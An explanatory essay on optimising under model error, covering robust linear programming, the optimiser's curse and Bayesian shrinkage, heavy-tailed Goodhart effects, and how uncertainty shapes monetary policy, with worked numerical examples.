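# Aggressive and conservative optimisation when the model may be wrong

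## What it means to optimise hard with an imperfect model

To optimise is to look for the action that does best by some standard. Engineers optimise when they choose the thickness of a beam, central banks when they set interest rates, and commuters when they decide what time to leave home. They cannot observe the results of an action before taking it, so they rely on a model, and every model contains errors. Statisticians, economists and control engineers have long studied how closely to follow such a model, and each field has its own terms for the parts of the problem.

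A *goal* is what the decision-maker wants. A *model* is the description of the world, including estimated quantities, that the decision-maker uses to predict the results of actions. *Model error* is any difference between the model's predictions and what happens, whether it comes from a wrong number or a wrong structure. Many goals are hard to measure, so people optimise a *proxy*, which is a measurable substitute for the goal. For example, a school might use exam results as a proxy for learning.

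*Optimisation strength* is how far the decision-maker pushes a choice toward the model's optimum, by searching more options, taking larger steps or keeping thinner margins. *Slack* is the distance the decision-maker deliberately keeps between the chosen action and either that optimum or a limit in the model. *Ambition* is how good a result the decision-maker demands. It is separate from strength because one can aim at a modest target with great precision, or stop at the first option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing.

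A few terms concern what the decision-maker knows about the errors. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before a given piece of evidence arrives, and a *posterior* is that distribution after it has been updated on the evidence using Bayes' rule. The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Maximin* selects the action whose worst result over a stated set of possibilities is best, without using probabilities.

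Three questions apply to every case of optimising with a faulty model, from fishing quotas to language models. How fast does the damage from a given error grow as one optimises harder? What does one lose by leaving slack, and what does one gain? Does stating the uncertainty explicitly remove the trade-off between exploiting the model and guarding against its errors?

### Why a near miss usually costs little

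Hard optimisation on a slightly wrong model is often harmless, for a reason that comes from elementary calculus. Suppose the payoff from an action x rises smoothly to a peak at x* and falls away smoothly on the other side. At the peak the slope is zero. A small miss m therefore has no first-order effect, and the loss begins with the second-order term:

loss ≈ ½ k m²

where k measures how sharply the curve bends at its peak. Doubling the miss quadruples the loss, and a miss one tenth as large costs one hundredth as much. Small errors in the model usually shift the choice by a roughly proportional amount, so their cost also shrinks with the square.

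In *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), the economist David Pannell describes the profit from spreading lime on acidic soil in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes gave a profit within 5% of the maximum. If the curve is close to quadratic near its peak, a grower half as far from the best rate as the ends of that range loses only about 1.25%. The range extends 0.9 tonnes below the best rate and 1.6 above it, which shows that the quadratic is an approximation that holds close to the peak. Pannell thinks this flatness is so common that it is among the most important empirical results in economics, and he complains that students hardly ever hear of it.

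Slack is of little benefit on such a curve. Suppose the model's errors average out to zero with variance v, and the decision-maker adds a deliberate margin d on one side. The average loss is then ½ k (v + d²). The margin adds ½ k d² to the loss without reducing the ½ k v due to errors. The added loss is small, though, for the same reason that the loss from errors is small, and Pannell points out that a grower can use this leeway to address other concerns, such as risk or ready cash.

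### Where small errors stop being cheap

The argument holds only when the peak is smooth and the results on both sides of it are tolerable. It fails when there is a sharp drop or a constraint close to the optimum, because missing in one direction is then much worse than missing in the other.

The standard case is a linear program, in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions of the choices. The objective therefore has no peak. Profit rises until it reaches some limit, and the optimum lies on that limit. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Linear Optimization*, a chapter in the manual of an optimisation program, works through a drug company's production plan. The optimal plan buys the raw material that is cheapest per gram of active agent and turns every gram into drugs, for a predicted profit of $8,820. If the raw material contains 2% less of the agent than the model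 assumed, output falls by 2%, but the company has already paid for the material, so profit drops by more than a fifth. If the material contains 2% more, the surplus earns nothing because the plan doesn't use it. With the two outcomes equally likely, profit averages roughly $7,900. A plan that must remain feasible at either value buys a slightly more expensive raw material whose content varies less, and it guarantees a profit of about $8,295.

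Larger problems can fail much more severely. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of such problems, and randomly changed the coefficients that looked like measurements by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90, the original optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than half of its required value.

One constraint in a program called PILOT4 shows how such a small error can cause a large violation. The constraint requires a long sum of positive and negative terms to reach at least 23.4. In the worst case, errors of 0.01% in the terms leave the sum short by about 105, which is 450% of the required value. Errors that small can add up to 105 only if the absolute values of the terms total at least a million. The optimal solution therefore satisfies the constraint only because very large terms cancel almost exactly, and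 the cancellation depends on digits that nobody measured.

The remedy was to require each constraint to hold for every value of the data within a stated range, which is maximin applied to the data. In the NETLIB problems, protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as those that had caused the damage, never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

Slack sometimes worsens predicted performance by more than this. The same paper treats the design of an antenna made of 40 rings, which should have low sensitivity in unwanted directions. The optimal design had a predicted level of 0.018, but when the rings' settings were off by random amounts of up to 0.1%, simulated levels ran from 97 to 536, which makes the antenna useless. A design that allowed for random errors had a predicted level of 0.065, about three and a half times as high, and stayed near that level in the simulations. A stricter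 design, built to withstand all the errors turning out badly at once, gave 0.110. The loss in predicted performance therefore depends on which combinations of errors the design must withstand.

Choosing among many options using noisy estimates creates a different problem. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error happened to be favourable, and this error tends to be larger when there are more candidates. If ten suppliers are equally good, the one with the highest estimated quality is just the one with the most favourable error. The square law doesn't help here, because choosing the highest estimate selects for an unusual error.

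Optimisation can also push the action into conditions where nobody has tested the model. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a truss, a frame of thin bars, which a designer wants to make as stiff as possible for a given weight. Their optimal truss was designed for a single load, so it left out material that would only have helped resist other loads. A stray load 1% the size of the main load then produced 17 times the main load's compliance, a measure of how far the structure gives way. They next designed a truss for the main load together with stray loads of up to 10% of its size. This truss's compliance under the main load was only 0.2% higher than the first truss's, and no load in the stated set raised it by more than 0.3%. For the first truss, the worst load in that set produced more than 3,000 times the main load's compliance.

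Proxies often fail as Goodhart's law describes. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure hard. Exam results that were a fair guide to learning while teachers ignored them may become a poor one after teachers have spent a year drilling past papers. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control. The more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's from 1997, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in *Goodhart’s Law*.

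### Catching the last train

A small calculation brings the cliff, the slack and the stated uncertainty together. A traveller wants to catch the day's last train. Missing it costs the equivalent of 600 minutes. The traveller has a good estimate of the average journey time to the station, but on any given day the journey may run longer or shorter, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is σ = 10 minutes. Slack s is the number of minutes by which the traveller leaves earlier than the average journey requires, or what Noland and Small (1995), in *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute*, call a "head start". Counting each minute of slack as one minute lost, the average cost is

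C(s) = s + 600 × P(error > s)

With no slack the traveller arrives too late half the time, so the expected penalty is 300 minutes. The first minutes of slack each lower that penalty by much more than a minute, and the traveller should keep adding slack until one more minute lowers it by exactly one minute. This happens when 600 φ(s/σ)/σ = 1, where φ is the standard normal density. For σ = 10 the solution is s ≈ 25.2. The chance of missing the train is then about 0.6%, which adds 3.5 minutes of expected penalty to the slack, for a total of about 29 minutes.

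Even someone following the best plan misses the train about once in 170 trips. The economist George Stigler made this point about flights. In the version given in Smithsonian magazine's *If You’ve Never Missed a Flight, You’re Probably Wasting Your Time*, people who have never missed one are probably spending too long in airports. Gans's *Hopping on an Earlier Flight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a formal model with a fixed penalty for a missed flight.

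Suppose the standard deviation is really 20 minutes. The table gives the average loss in minutes for several amounts of slack, first for each standard deviation and then for a traveller who thinks the two are equally likely.

| Slack (minutes) | Cost if σ = 10 | Cost if σ = 20 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 105 | 195 | 150 |
| 25.2 (best if σ = 10) | 29 | 87 | 58 |
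| 38 (best for the average) | 38 | 55 | 47 |
| 44.6 (best if σ = 20) | 45 | 52 | 48 |

If σ is actually 20, the plan that was best for σ = 10 loses the traveller about 87 minutes on average, because the chance of missing the train rises from 0.6% to more than 10%. With the correct σ, the traveller would have left about 45 minutes of slack and lost an average of about 52. Overestimating σ does less harm, since a traveller who plans for 20 when it is actually 10 loses an average of about 45 minutes instead of 29. That is 16 minutes more than necessary, compared with 35 for the traveller who underestimated σ.

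The fixed penalty also affects how slack should grow with uncertainty. When the penalty for lateness is proportional to the minutes late, as in *The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010), the cost of the best plan rises linearly with the standard deviation of the trip time. Missing the last train carries the same penalty whether the traveller is one minute late or fifty. Here, doubling the standard deviation raises the best slack from 25 minutes to 45, less than double, and the traveller accepts a higher chance of missing the train (about 1.3%) because each extra minute of slack now reduces that chance by less.

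A traveller who is unsure of the standard deviation can include that doubt in the calculation too. If 10 and 20 minutes are equally likely, maximising expected utility gives about 38 minutes of slack. Maximin gives 45, because the larger standard deviation is worse however much slack the traveller leaves. If one journey then takes 25 minutes longer than average, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the larger standard deviation from 50% to about 84%, and the slack that maximises expected utility rises to about 43 minutes. Maximin still gives 45, because the same two standard deviations are still possible.

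Once the traveller has stated the uncertainty, it determines the amount of slack, and no separate rule of caution is necessary. But if the stated uncertainty is wrong, the damage returns. Suppose roadworks have raised the standard deviation to 40 minutes, a value to which the prior gave no probability. Statisticians call this *misspecification*, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities the model considers. The 38-minute plan then has an average loss of about 141 minutes, while a traveller who knew about the roadworks would have left 76 minutes of slack and had an average loss of about 93.

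## Choosing the option with the best estimate

A firm comparing investment projects and a foundation comparing charities both estimate the value of each option and choose the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are their model, and they optimise harder by considering more options.

### Why the winner disappoints

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero for any given true value. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the highest of several tends to be too high, as with the ten equally good suppliers. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the resulting disappointment can be large, and gave the effect its name.

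The effect also occurs when some options are better than others. Call the truly best option A. The winning estimate is at least as high as A's estimate, or A would have won, so on average it is at least as high as A's true value. The chosen option is worth no more than A, so the winning estimate is too high on average, unless the errors are so small that they never affect which option wins.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth zero, whose estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages 0.85. A decision-maker who chooses that option and believes its estimate is therefore disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

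Disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because errors then have less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lay a fixed distance apart, but the disappointments they published in 2006 were too low, and they corrected them in 2007. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (originally 0.22). When they are two standard deviations apart, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.21 (originally 0.05).

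At a distance of two, the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option by 0.05 on average, which is the figure given first. The second figure is 0.16 higher because 8% of choices are wrong, and wrong choices usually lose 2 in value. The 0.16 is the only loss of value, since the 0.05 is an over-optimistic forecast about an option that the decision-maker was right to choose.

The statistician Andrew Gelman draws the same distinction in a post of July 2026, *The optimizer’s curse*, where he argues that the curse affects the forecast, not the decision. His example is a tree of many separate decisions, each between two options, where the analyst wants to know the value of the whole tree. If the two options in each pair are equally good and the errors have standard deviation 1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. Averaging over a thousand such decisions does not reduce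 this error, because selection biases every one of them upward.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value and to combine it with a prior. With normal distributions the calculation is short. Let μ be an option's true value and y its estimate, or score. Before seeing the score, the decision-maker's prior for μ is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. Given μ, the score is normal around μ with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to

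exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean lies where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − μ)/τ² + (y − μ)/σ² = 0, and solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

m + w(y − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it moves the score toward the prior mean. The weight w is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the errors are comparatively large. A decision-maker who knew that all options like the three worthless ones were worth zero would have τ = 0 and therefore w = 0, and would correctly forecast a value of zero for each of the three.

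Shrinkage removes the average disappointment because it estimates an option's value given its score. An unbiased score is right on average across the scores that an option of a given value might receive, but the decision-maker knows the score and not the value. The posterior mean is the average value of options with that score. If the prior and the error distribution are right, it stays correct even when the decision-maker picks the option because of its score, however many options were considered.

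### What a longer search gains

Considering more options can raise the average true value of the winner, even though it also increases disappointment. Suppose that true values and errors both have standard deviation 1 and that the prior mean is zero. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and w is one half. With n options, the winner's average score is √2 times the average maximum of n standard normal draws, which rises with n. Its average true value is half its average score, so it rises too.

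| Options searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average value of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

As the number of options grows, disappointment rises from 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.3, but the value of the chosen option rises too. Errors waste part of the search, so the chosen option is worth about 71% of the best one available, however many options there are. Even so, the curse by itself is not a reason to search less.

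Searching more options adds less value than the raw scores indicate. Going from 10 options to 100 raises the winning score by 1.4 but the winner's value by only 0.7. If the extra search costs one unit of value, it looks worthwhile on the raw scores but isn't. The same problem affects the decision to proceed at all. If carrying out the best of 10 projects costs 1.5, a score of 2.2 seems to justify it, but the project is worth only 1.1 on average.

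### When shrinkage changes the choice

When all the scores are equally reliable and the options share a prior, shrinkage pulls the forecasts toward the prior mean without changing their order, so the choice stays the same. The order can change when reliability differs. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 has w = 0.2 and is worth 0.6 on average. An option that scores 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has w = 0.8 and is worth 0.8 on average. The second option is the better choice despite its lower score, and the first would have to score more than 4 to overtake it.

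A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* offers a puzzle. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label estimating the number. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine gives the true number plus the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, an error with a standard deviation of about 8. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice, even though another is marked 60.

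Poorly understood options tend to have the noisiest estimates, and ranking options by raw estimates favours those with the largest errors. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on the optimiser's curse (2019), one commenter worried about comparing AI safety research, whose value is very hard to estimate, with direct cash transfers to poor households, whose short-term benefits are much easier to measure.

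### Errors with heavy tails

Longer searches found better options in the table above because the errors were normally distributed. Large normal errors are so rare that a very high score almost always requires a high value too. If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6.

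Some errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme ones are much more common. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa consider the case where the densities of value and error both fall off as exp(−√x). A score of 100 is then about 60 times more likely to consist of an error of 100 and a value of 0 than of 50 each. A very high score therefore comes almost entirely from either value or error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values, it comes from error.

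Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. Let the score be the sum of the value μ and an error ε that is independent of it, and suppose that the decision-maker accepts only options that score at least t. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails, then

E[μ | μ + ε ≥ t] → E[μ] as t → ∞

In words, as the threshold rises without limit, the average value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option picked at random. The theorem has three conditions besides independence:

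- The value has a finite mean.
- The errors are *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The chance of a value above t shrinks faster than the chance of an error above t, by a factor that grows faster than t itself.

A companion theorem covers errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal errors do. With such errors, the average value of the accepted options grows without limit as t rises, provided the value has no upper limit.

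To see how much the tails matter, suppose the values are standard normal and the errors can be of two kinds, both with standard deviation 1.73. One kind is normal, and the other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. For standard normal values, the average value of options scoring above t equals the density of scores at t divided by the share of scores above t, which gives the following figures.

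| Minimum score t | Average value, normal errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 7.53 | 0.10 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best threshold is between 2 and 3. One option in nine scores above 2, while only about one in 890 scores above 10, and the options above 10 are worth a third as much on average as those above 2. Mild selection does slightly better with heavy-tailed errors than with normally distributed ones, because most of the heavy-tailed errors are small. Someone who tested the scores only under mild selection would therefore not see that the average value falls at higher thresholds.

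A decision-maker who knows the shape of the errors can avoid it. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a decision-maker using Bayes' rule values an option that scores 3 at about 1.0 and an option that scores 10 at about 0.4, since a score of 10 is probably a large error. The posterior mean peaks at scores between 3 and 4 and declines at higher scores. Once the decision-maker has found an option in that range, further searching gains almost nothing but does no harm. A decision-maker who also used Bayes' rule but wrongly assumed normal errors of the same standard deviation would underestimate the chance of very large errors. They would shrink every score to a quarter, value the option that scored 10 at 2.5, and choose it.

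The theorems assume that errors are independent of value, and their conclusions can fail in either direction when errors depend on value. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which errors are normal and average zero at every value, but harder selection doesn't raise the average value without limit. Values are standard normal, mediocre options (those with values between −1 and 1) have errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. To score above a high threshold t, an option needs either a true value above t or a mediocre value and an error of nearly t. As t rises, the chance of so large a value falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), and the chance of so large an error falls more slowly, roughly as exp(−t²/8), so nearly all the options that pass are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average value at zero, but it is 1, because mediocre options with values close to 1 need the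 smallest errors to pass, and a higher threshold favours them more strongly. If every option had errors with variance 4, independent of its value, the average would grow without limit. Measuring the excellent options perfectly makes selection worse here, because they no longer get the large positive errors that mediocre options do.

Thomas and Kwa say in their post that independence probably fails in practice, because they expect complicated plans both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. One reviewer of the post thinks the assumption is too implausible for most applications. He thinks proxies usually fail because their relation to the goal changes in unfamiliar conditions. For example, smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifelike dummies.

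Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up with an average option only returns the decision-maker to the starting point. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill when it learns another. Selecting high scores never does worse on average than choosing at random if errors are independent of value, but it can do worse if errors depend on value, even with unbiased scores.

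### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires a prior, and a critic can fairly ask where it comes from. Chris Smith, an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell for about two and a half years, raises this question in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the Bayesian remedy may work very well for an organisation with a long record of its estimates and the results that followed. But few charitable programmes have such a record, and some causes that donors consider are entirely new.

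Chris Smith thinks the substitutes people use when they lack data are inadequate. One is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but Smith argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Another is to state an intuition as a prior, which GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky prefers to building one from the few considerations he can name. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight, but he doubts that they take the form of a distribution, and he thinks that calling the result Bayesian makes it seem more precise than it is.

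The choice of prior can determine which option looks best. In the earlier example, the option that scored 1 beat the noisy option that scored 3 because the prior standard deviation was 1. If the standard deviation of true values is above about 1.27, the noisy option is better. A decision-maker with no track record could hardly know how widely true values vary.

Chris Smith's critics in the forum thread answered that one can always specify a prior. He replied that a prior is easy to state but hard to defend. The critics also said that adjusting for the curse often leaves the ranking unchanged, and pointed out that his alternatives are also subject to the curse. He recommends favouring options that look good under several models, but this is also a form of selection, and it will tend to pick options that look good under more models than they should.

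Declining to choose a prior doesn't settle the issue either. Taking scores at face value means setting w = 1, the limit as τ grows without bound. This assumes that true values vary enormously compared with the errors, which is rarely plausible for options that are hard to evaluate. The objection is stronger against confidence in a particular amount of shrinkage than against shrinkage itself.

Part of the prior can come from the options' own scores. In a *hierarchical model*, the analyst treats the mean and spread of the true values as unknown and infers them from all the scores. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler used such a model, and that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently used one in a 2007 paper. Smith and Winkler applied it to a choice among many options of differing reliability, and Gelman's paper applied it to many choices between two options.

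In the coin example, the nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight w is therefore about 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4 coins. That is just below the 50 coins in the reliable box, so the analyst correctly chooses the reliable box without having been told how many coins such boxes usually contain.

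The margin is small, though, and nine labels give only a rough idea of the spread. If the standard deviation of the true contents were above about 3 coins, instead of the 2.2 estimated from the labels, the box marked 60 would be the better choice. A full hierarchical analysis would average over the plausible spreads, but with so few boxes its answer would still depend on the analyst's prior assumption about the spread. With several hundred boxes, that assumption would hardly matter.

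Hierarchical models therefore work best as an answer to Chris Smith when there are many comparable options and the analyst knows roughly how large the errors are. They help less with a cause unlike any in the data, because the analyst must still decide which group it belongs to. They also provide little information about the tails of the error distribution, since a few hundred ordinary scores may contain no extreme errors, and a longer search brings such errors to the top of the list.

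## Setting policy when its effect is uncertain

A central bank that expects inflation to exceed its target raises interest rates, which discourages borrowing and spending and eventually slows the rise in prices. To decide how much to raise them, it must estimate from its model how far inflation will miss the target if rates stay the same, and how much each percentage point of increase will lower inflation. Errors in these two estimates affect the decision in different ways.

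### When the size of the uncertainty doesn't matter

Call the expected miss the gap, g, and the change in policy the dose, u. Each unit of dose closes b units of the gap, and an unpredictable shock e, which averages zero, adds to the result. The remaining miss is

y = g − bu + e

Suppose the loss is y², so large misses are disproportionately bad. If the shock has variance v, the average loss is (g − bu)² + v. The dose doesn't affect v, so the best dose is g/b, which closes the whole expected gap. Larger shocks make the bank worse off but don't change the best dose. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, meaning that the best action depends only on the mean of the unknown quantity and not on its spread. A deliberate margin was useless on the smooth peak of the lime grower's profit curve for the same reason.

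Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 showed that certainty equivalence extends to long sequences of decisions. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) gives the conditions as a quadratic objective, linear laws of motion and normally distributed shocks. Under these conditions, the decision-maker can work out the best plan as if the future were known, then replace each unknown future value with its best forecast.

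Central banks usually move interest rates in small steps, and the traditional explanation is uncertainty. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, points out that uncertainty about shocks cannot justify this habit.

### Brainard's smaller dose

In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who is unsure of the policy's own effect. Each unit of dose now closes β of the gap, where β has mean b and variance s² and is independent of the shock. The average loss becomes

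(g − bu)² + s²u² + v

The new term, s²u², is the variance that the policy itself creates, and it grows with the square of the dose. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2b(g − bu) + 2s²u = 0, so the best dose is

u = bg / (b² + s²)

This is smaller than g/b whenever s is above zero. As Barlevy (2010) explains in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, the policymaker accepts missing the target on average in return for a less variable result. Economists call this *attenuation*.

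Suppose the gap is 10 and the mean effect is 1. The table gives the average loss for several doses, leaving out v because v is the same for every dose.

| Dose | Average loss if s = 0.5 | Average loss if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 31 | 50 |
| 8 | 20 | 68 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 |

If s is 0.5, the full dose of 10 hits the target on average but has an average loss of 25. The best dose is 8, which has an average loss of 20. It falls 2 units short of the target on average, which adds 4 to the loss, but it cuts the variance that the policy creates from 25 to 16.

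If s is really 1, the dose of 8 gives a loss of 68, compared with 50 for the best dose, 5. The full dose gives a loss of 100, no better than doing nothing. As with the traveller's slack, underestimating the uncertainty is the worse mistake. Here it adds 18 to the loss, whereas overestimating it, by choosing 5 when s is really 0.5, adds only 11.

The best dose is the full dose multiplied by b²/(b² + s²), which has the same form as the weight used to shrink an estimate. Loss rises smoothly away from the best dose, exceeding its minimum by (b² + s²) times the squared distance, so small misses add little loss. Greater uncertainty (a larger s) moves the best dose toward zero and makes the loss curve steeper around it.

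Like the traveller, a bank that is unsure of s can average over its possible values. If s is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the variance of β averages 0.625 and the best dose is about 6.2.

Larger doses also reveal more about β, an advantage the formula omits. Suppose β is normally distributed and constant from year to year, and shocks have a standard deviation of 5. Observing the result of a dose of 8 lowers the variance of β from 0.25 to 0.15, and a dose of 10 lowers it to 0.125. Because the loss changes little near 8, learning justifies a slightly larger dose, but the full dose of 10 adds 5 to the current loss for little extra precision.

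### Guarding against the worst effect

A bank that cannot estimate the variance of β may still know a range for it. Barlevy applies maximin to Brainard's problem and finds that, if every value in the range is positive, the policymaker should divide the gap by the midpoint of the range. This policy makes the loss equal at both ends of the range.

For a range from 0.5 to 1.5, the midpoint is 1, so maximin gives the full dose of 10. If the two ends are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.5 and Brainard's dose is 8. That dose loses 4 if the policy turns out strong and 36 if it turns out weak, an average of 20, while the full dose loses 25 either way. Maximin favours the larger dose because the dose of 8 does worst when it is too small.

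Maximin can raise or lower the dose, depending on the shape of the range. A range from 0.5 to 2.5 gives a dose of 6.7, because the main danger is that the policy will have too strong an effect. A range from 0.1 to 1.5 gives a dose of 12.5.

If the policy might have no effect or the wrong effect, the maximin choice is to do nothing. When the effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.5, the dose is about 13.2, but if the lower end is −0.01, the dose is zero. The worst-case losses are almost the same, at 97 and 100. But if the effect is actually 1, the loss is about 11 with a dose of 13.2 and 100 with no dose. Barlevy thinks some readers will find this unappealing, since a tiny difference in one scenario determines the policy in all the others.

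The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule for *Knightian uncertainty*, uncertainty that the decision-maker cannot reduce to a single probability distribution. The decision-maker keeps the present policy unless an alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution considered (*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, 2000). If β lies between 0.5 and 1.5, every dose up to 13.3 passes this test, and the rule doesn't determine which one to choose. If β might be slightly negative, no dose passes, so the bank leaves its policy unchanged.

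### When uncertainty favours stronger action

Attenuation occurs because Brainard's policymaker creates more variance by acting more strongly. Other kinds of uncertainty can make a stronger response the safer one.

One example is a policy whose effect is correlated with the shock. If β and e have covariance c, the average loss gains the term −2cu, and the best dose becomes (bg + c)/(b² + s²). When c is positive, the policy tends to be stronger when the shock has made the overshoot worse, so a larger dose acts as insurance. In the earlier example with s = 0.5, if the shocks have a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of 0.75 with β, then c is 3 and the best dose is 10.4, which is more than the full dose. With a correlation of −0.75, the best dose is 5.6.

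Central bankers more often discuss uncertainty about persistence, or how much of today's inflation will carry over. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, finds that this uncertainty may justify a stronger response to shocks, because the response makes future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about other parameters weakens the response in his model. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), the result about persistence goes back to Roger Craine's 1979 work, and several more complex models have since confirmed it.

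Suppose the bank leaves a gap of z this year, and the fraction of it that remains next year has variance p. The gap then adds pz² to the variance of next year's inflation. The bank can reduce this variance by acting more strongly to close the gap, whereas in Brainard's case stronger action adds variance.

Persistent shocks also make some errors more expensive than others. In a simple model of Barlevy's, a fraction ρ of each shock carries over to the next period, and the policymaker must respond before seeing the new shock. The response is a fixed multiple, a, of the previous shock. If ρ were known, the best a would be ρ. Otherwise the extra loss, measured in units of the variance of new disturbances, is

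(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Setting a to the average, 0.7, misses by 0.2 either way, but the loss is about four times as large when ρ is 0.9, because the shocks accumulate. The average loss is therefore smallest when a is about 0.82. Maximin sets a to about 0.77, so in this case a policymaker who minimises the average loss acts more strongly than one who guards against the worst case. However, the policymaker in this model must keep the same a forever and cannot learn ρ from experience.

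With two targets, a policy can be more aggressive toward one and more cautious toward the other. Barlevy gives a simplified version of a 2002 model by Marc Giannoni, in which a shock raises inflation and the bank can lower it only by reducing output. Suppose the shock adds 1 point to inflation and the bank gives equal weight to squared misses in inflation and output. If each point of lost output is known to lower inflation by 1 point, the bank should let inflation rise by 0.5 points. If the effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the worst case is 0.5, because lowering inflation then requires the largest loss of output. Under maximin, the bank therefore lets inflation rise by 0.8 points, protecting output more aggressively and fighting inflation less.

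### Robust control

In these examples the policymaker knows which number is in doubt. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted *robust control*, a method from engineering, for policymakers who distrust their model more generally. The policymaker starts from a central model and imagines an opponent who distorts its shocks to do as much damage as possible. The distortion can change from period to period and depend on past events, but its total squared size cannot exceed a stated limit. The policymaker chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. This is maximin over all models within a certain distance of the central one.

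Another version replaces the limit with a penalty on the opponent, equal to θ times the squared distortion. A small θ represents serious distrust of the model.

As a one-period example, suppose the gap is 10, each unit of the dose u closes one unit of it, and changing the interest rate itself adds to the loss. With a distortion d, the loss is (10 + d − u)² + u². A bank that trusts its model sets d to zero and chooses a dose of 5.

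Let θ be 3, so that the opponent maximises the loss minus 3d². Given d, the bank's best dose is (10 + d)/2. Given u, the opponent's best distortion is (10 − u)/2. Both conditions hold when d = 2 and u = 6. Compared with a dose of 5, a dose of 6 raises the loss from 50 to 52 if the central model is correct, and lowers it from 74 to 72 if the gap is 2 larger. As θ falls toward 1, the dose rises toward 10. If θ is below 1, the opponent can increase the loss minus θd² without limit, whatever the bank does.

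The bank's dose of 6 is also what an ordinary bank would choose if it forecast a gap of 12. Hansen and Sargent prove a general version of this result, a modified form of certainty equivalence. The robust policymaker plans in the same way as the ordinary one but uses forecasts from the distorted model.

The robust policy is more aggressive here because the opponent does the most damage by widening the gap. Early applications of robustness to monetary policy also produced aggressive rules, and some economists concluded that it always does. Barlevy attributes the aggressiveness to the models in those papers, since maximin can weaken the policy response when the policy's effect is uncertain.

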